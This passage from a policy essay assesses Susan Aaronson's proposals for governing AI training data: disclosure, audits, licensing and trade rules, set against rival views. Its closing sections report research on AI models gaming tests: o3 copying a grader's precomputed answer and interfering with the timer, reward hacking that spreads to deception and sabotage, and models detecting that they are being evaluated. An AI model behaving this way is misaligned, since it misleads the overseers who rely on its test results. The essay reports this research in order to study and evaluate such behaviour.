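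Aaronson also acknowledges that her proposals could lead to trade disputes. Most high-risk models are American or Chinese, so foreign governments could see a European rule on data provenance as discriminatory, even if nobody intended it to be. A country that required developers to document their data might then have to defend the rule under the trade agreements she hopes to extend.

### What her remedies would require

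Most of Aaronson's American proposals are in the Barron's article, and others are in *Data Disquiet*. She asks Congress to pass a national privacy law defining people's rights over their data and the duties of organisations that collect, use and sell it. One body would be responsible for data protection. Congress would first have to settle whether the law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals could sue under it. Disputes over these two questions helped to block bills in 2022 and 2024.

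The privacy law would fill the largest gap the Hub found in the United States. But Europe's GDPR had been in force for more than four years when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a Polish researcher later complained that the company could not fully explain how it had processed people's data. A privacy law would also not address copyright or errors in text that is not about a person.

Her most distinctive proposal relies on investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would require companies to disclose how they acquire and use data for AI, on the grounds that bad data is a financial risk. In *Data Disquiet* she suggests quarterly reports. The SEC would have to decide how much detail investors need, and companies would surely argue that their data sources are trade secrets. Investors' interests can also differ from the public's, since a company's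 share price might rise after it disclosed that it had used people's posts without asking.

Aaronson concedes that corporate governance rules do not cover government bodies, privately held firms or public benefit companies, whose charters commit them to a social purpose as well as profit. The gap is serious because OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held when she wrote. She is mistaken about public benefit companies, which must follow securities law like any other company if they sell shares on a stock exchange. A bill she mentions, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023, which Congress did not pass, would have avoided the problem by relying on the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, whose powers extend to private companies.

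She is more tentative about licensing. She suggests that Congress should at least "examine" whether AI firms that scrape the web need a government licence that would require them to check that the data they collect is consistent, complete and true. Lawmakers would first have to distinguish these firms from search engines, archives and academic researchers, which also scrape the web. A regulator would have to accept tests on samples, since no company could check every page. A developer might avoid the rule by buying data that someone else had scraped abroad. A costly licence would also favour the largest companies.

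Outside audits would make her disclosure rules more credible. Developers would have to tell auditors where their data came from and how they tested it for accuracy, validity and completeness. The auditors would verify that this information was complete, and she wants them to examine synthetic data too. For the reasons that Shen and colleagues give, the auditors would need access to the data itself. They could then check whether a company had excluded a pirate library, but certifying a data set as representative would be much harder. Because developers would hire the auditors, the auditors might also hesitate to fail them.

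Finally, Aaronson wants international rules on scraping and data flows. She doubts that the WTO is the best place to negotiate them but knows of no other international body with binding rules on data. She acknowledges that an agreement on data flows would clarify when a country may block a transfer, for example to protect privacy, but not whether scraping across borders is legal. Developing countries could use their data as leverage in such talks, though many would rather keep control of it.

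### American law and trade talks since then

California has gone further than Congress on disclosure. Its law AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the data sets and whether the data include personal information, copyrighted material or synthetic data. The law applies to both private and listed companies, so it avoids the main weakness of Aaronson's SEC proposal. But it does not require an outside audit or any standard of quality, and it sets no specific penalty. OpenAI's statement under the law uses broad categories, which shows how little a developer may choose to reveal. The AI company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets.

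American courts have meanwhile taken up some of the issues that Aaronson wanted regulators to handle. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books could be fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission, but he did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. In the same week as the *Bartz* ruling, another judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had not produced enough evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that in many cases such training would be illegal.

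The Anthropic case supports Aaronson's view that provenance matters, since the company's liability depended on where it got the books. It also shows that governing data by type can be effective, because copyright owners have a reason to sue and can make a developer reveal its sources in court. Nobody has a comparable reason to sue over an unrepresentative data set.

There has been less progress on privacy. Without a general privacy law, the United States relies on narrower measures such as a Justice Department rule, effective April 2025, that restricts transfers of bulk sensitive data to China, Russia and other "countries of concern". The rule protects Americans from hostile governments but not from American developers. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes two alliances that Congress could follow, one that wants to curb the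 big technology companies and one that wants to speed up the adoption of AI. Aaronson's proposals would probably fare better with the first.

About 90 WTO members have been negotiating rules on electronic commerce. In July 2024 they produced a "stabilized text", which contains language on personal data but no binding commitment to let data flow freely. Aaronson points out that it "says nothing about AI". The United States had already withdrawn its support for some of the proposed rules in late 2023 because it wanted room to regulate its own data giants. Adding the agreement to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus among all members, so any one of them can block it.

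Regional agreements are moving faster. Governments in the Indo-Pacific are writing AI provisions into their trade deals, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Trade in AI*. In North America, however, the United States declined on July 1, 2026, to extend its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico to 2042. The pact now faces annual reviews and will expire in 2036 unless the three countries renew it. It has served as a model for other digital trade rules, which Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) criticise in *The Digital Trade Data Heist* for restricting how governments regulate data. The annual reviews give the three governments a chance to change the pact's data rules, if they can agree on the changes.

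## Reception and the case for starting elsewhere

Researchers in trade and development took up Aaronson's ideas about data before she applied them to chatbots. The United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) listed three of her publications in a literature review for its *Digital Economy Report 2021* (2021). It summed up her position in *Data Is Different* as "Free flow, with rules", called the argument relatively balanced and noted her five-step plan. It listed as a drawback that the paper keeps closely to rules linked to trade. The review is about data that crosses borders, so it is evidence of interest in her trade work, not in her later case about training data. The same is true of the Cambridge volume, edited by the trade law scholar Mira Burri, that reprinted the paper.

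Her work on training data has spread mainly through invitations and summaries. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, host the slides of her October 2023 talk. Aaronson suggests in the slides that chatbots may push scientists to document their data better, but may also make them less willing to share it without payment. In Australia, RIMPA (2024), an association of records managers, told readers that *Data Disquiet* shows an "urgent need for global standards". The Living Library, an online digest of governance research, ran an excerpt from the Barron's article.

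Other invitations have little to do with this argument. *The Mixed Political Economy of AI*, an interview from EAEPE, a European association of political economists, introduces a keynote on AI nationalism, competition and the risk that governments will pay for too much AI capacity. The US National Science Foundation helped fund *Data Disquiet*, but a research grant doesn't mean the government accepts the findings.

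There is much less evidence that she has changed policy. The federal government has adopted none of the proposals in her Barron's article, in which she also called for reconsidering whether web scraping should be legal. The European Union and California now require summaries of training data, similar to the disclosure she wants, but others proposed such disclosure first. Computer scientists led by Timnit Gebru suggested standard "datasheets" for data sets in 2018. Committees of the European Parliament backed a public summary of copyrighted training data in May 2023, a month before the Barron's article. Aaronson may have helped make the case for such rules, but she is unlikely to have been the first to make it.

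UNCTAD directly criticizes her paper in its remark about trade. The objections that follow come from wider debates about data, trade and AI, and were not replies to her.

### Cohen's case for treating data as infrastructure

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, is Aaronson's nearest ally and reached a similar view independently. In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), she argues that American and European regulators have concentrated on AI models and their uses and neglected the data sets. None of her 112 footnotes cites Aaronson. Cohen goes further than Aaronson usually does, writing that "the project of AI governance is, unavoidably, a data governance project".

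Cohen thinks of very large data sets as infrastructure, like roads or a power grid. Many activities depend on infrastructure, and its design shapes what people do, but they seldom notice it until it breaks. Much of the web's text comes from platforms built to make people react and share, where posts that get a strong reaction encourage more like them. The web also contains advertisements disguised as reviews or articles. A model that learns from this material picks up its patterns and styles. Cohen blames these patterns for two faults, which she calls simulation (hallucination) and sociopathy (amoral or antisocial output).

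Aaronson worries that scraped data leaves people out. Cohen has a different complaint. She would think even a complete and faithful copy of the web bad for training, because the platforms have already influenced what people post there.

Aaronson and Cohen both want developers to disclose where their data came from. Cohen calls this "a necessary first step" and says it need not mean publishing the data itself. But she considers it "foolhardy" to rely on companies or outside auditors to ensure that disclosure is adequate, and cites the history of financial regulation, including research on Enron and the credit rating agencies. Aaronson's plan depends on outside auditors and borrows its disclosure rules from financial regulation, whereas Cohen wants regulators to monitor developers directly.

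Cohen would then restrict three kinds of data: records of how people engage with content, data from paid promotion, and data from coordinated fake accounts. She would remove them from the supply chain, starting with the manufacturer, as regulators do with a chemical they find dangerous in any amount. She would also have the government supervise synthetic data and fund research on models that learn from small, carefully chosen data sets. She doubts that treating AI as a public utility would be enough, since utility regulation mostly deals with prices and access, and a power company can offer everyone cheap electricity while still burning coal.

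Cohen explains clearly why a list of sources may not reveal what is wrong with a data set. Her remedy has less support. She cites no experiment that compares models trained with and without the material she wants to restrict, and a developer would struggle to tell a post written to attract attention from any other post. The work of Kalai and colleagues also implies that removing this material would not end hallucination. Cohen predicts that more powerful models trained on more of this data are "virtually certain" to make both faults worse, but the evidence on factual errors suggests the opposite. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5, when reasoning and with web search available, was about 80 percent less likely than its earlier model o3 to give an answer containing a factual error.

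### What data rules cost

Aaronson herself cites Nick Wallace and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation. In 2018 they warned that the GDPR would make AI more expensive in Europe, because companies would need people to review important automated decisions and could not freely reuse data for new purposes.

Later research found that the GDPR did have drawbacks. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, linked it to less AI patenting overall and a shift toward AI that needs less user data. Restrictions on data flows can also hurt small companies most. UNCTAD cites a 2020 study by Ferracane and colleagues in which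 small and medium-sized firms accounted for the loss of productivity.

These studies measure the effects of privacy law and limits on data transfers, but not what it would cost a developer to publish its sources or check a data set for gaps. Disclosure seems affordable, since the small Swiss team behind Apertus produced the best of the European summaries that Blankvoort and colleagues reviewed. Aaronson also tried to build on companies' existing duties. She chose the SEC partly because it already required firms to report hacks of their data. Her licences and audits would probably cost far more than disclosure, and she gives no estimate for either.

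*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the WTO, estimated that world output would fall by about 5 percent if every country fully restricted its data flows. Output would also fall, by almost 1 percent, if every country abolished its rules on data flows, because people would lose trust. It would rise by nearly 2 percent if all countries combined open flows with safeguards. These estimates depend on how the economists modelled trust, which is hard to measure, but they support something close to Aaronson's "free flow, with rules".

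Better rules could even save developers money. *Rethinking AI data*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, cites an IBM finding that a shortage of high-quality data was developers' biggest challenge in 2024. Clear terms for sharing data might ease that shortage, but a ban on scraping without such terms would make it worse.

### Whether trade agreements should govern data

The North American trade agreement prohibits its members from restricting cross-border data transfers that a company needs for its business. It also bars them from requiring companies to use local computers. Rangel and colleagues argue that large technology firms sought such terms to escape regulation at home. Members can enforce the terms with trade sanctions, and a government that changes its mind can amend them only if every other member agrees.

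They list recent American policies that conflict with the idea of unrestricted data flows. For example, a 2024 federal law bans data brokers from sending sensitive personal data to foreign adversaries, and California requires that some medical records on reproductive health stay in the state. Katherine Tai, the US trade representative under President Biden, said it would be "policy suicide" to set international data rules before settling domestic ones.

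Aaronson, however, called Tai's announcement withdrawing support for data-flow rules at the WTO "startling" in an article titled *The U.S.-Led Digital Trade World Order Is Under Attack by the U.S.* (2023). Yet her own 2018 plan put national data policies before international rules, which is the order Tai wanted. She had also warned that governments did not know when they could use the exceptions in trade agreements. She had therefore already raised much of this objection herself.

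Aaronson's best reply is that trade agreements differ. Maciel (2026) explains in *Data and Digital Trade Law* that some agreements limit governments' power to restrict data flows, while others set up regulated ways to share data safely. Rangel and colleagues accept that many countries have signed agreements that leave more room for regulation. The United States has put the strictest terms into only two agreements, the North American one and one with Japan. Even an agreement that bars a government from restricting data transfers doesn't stop it from making developers disclose their training data, so most of Aaronson's domestic proposals could go ahead.

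The objection is more serious for the developing countries she wants to help. In its recent agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia, the United States required its partners to let data flow freely but accepted no such duty itself. A weaker country may lose control of its data before it has written a national plan. In *AI and Trade* (2025), her response to a WTO report, Aaronson also mentions using trade policy reviews, in which WTO members examine one another's policies, to learn more about global data markets. This use of the trade system would avoid that risk because the reviews do not bind anyone to a rule.

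### Computing power, model tests and rules on use

A government could also start by regulating chips. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised processors, and few companies can make them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can detect, count and withhold chips, whereas data is easy to copy and hard to trace. The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold for computing power. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must test it and reduce its risks.

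A regulator can use such a threshold to identify who is building a powerful model, but not whose work the model was trained on or whom the data left out, which are Aaronson's main concerns. The threshold can also miss smaller models, which become more capable as developers improve their methods.

Tests of finished models have a broader reach, because they can reveal a fault whether it came from the data, the training or the design. Cohen dismisses them as at best an indirect way to deal with problems in data, but being indirect is an advantage when nobody knows the cause of a fault. Tests can still mislead, since models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance.

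A developer who finds a fault may not be able to repair it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, report that methods for making a trained model forget something often leave some of the information behind or damage the model in other ways. This is good evidence for Aaronson's premise that some faults in data are hard to fix later, particularly when a model has learned private or copyrighted material it should never have had.

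Rules on use and liability apply where the harm occurs, which is how the Air Canada customer got his refund. They work less well when victims do not know AI has harmed them, or when the harm is too small or too widely spread for anyone to sue. Aaronson does not reject these controls, and she has begun to study companies' behaviour more broadly, including in a paper with Moreno on whether OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek act responsibly toward their users.

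### Agents that cheat

Some of the most serious warnings about AI now concern training by reward. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they learn to game the grading.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, described a clear case of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the grading software had already calculated, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, and it said no every time.

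A provenance record would not reveal cheating that a model learns from how its tasks are scored. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used rewards to train it on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work elsewhere. When the team told the model that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, it cheated just as much, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

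The documents mattered in this experiment because they taught the model the tricks. But changing one instruction had a large effect on the model's behavior, and an auditor with a perfect list of the documents would have missed the change. To find the cause, the auditor would need the tasks, the scoring rules, the instructions and tests of the finished model.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Controlling data works much better when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models that anyone can download, which are hard to make safe because users can retrain them and undo the developer's safeguards. The team filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training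 computation.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. When the team retrained them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, the knowledge was far harder to restore than in models with safeguards added after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a question or through a search tool. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because much of the relevant skill is ordinary programming.

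This is stronger evidence for governing data early than most of what Aaronson offers, although she seldom discusses data as a way to limit what a model can do. It also complicates her standard of data quality. O'Brien and colleagues made their models safer by making the data less complete, so a rule requiring complete data would need an exception for material a developer had good reason to leave out. Her disclosure rules would also need to change, because a list of sources might include a biology archive without showing whether the developer had removed the dangerous papers. A regulator would have to ask what the developer filtered out and how it tested the result.
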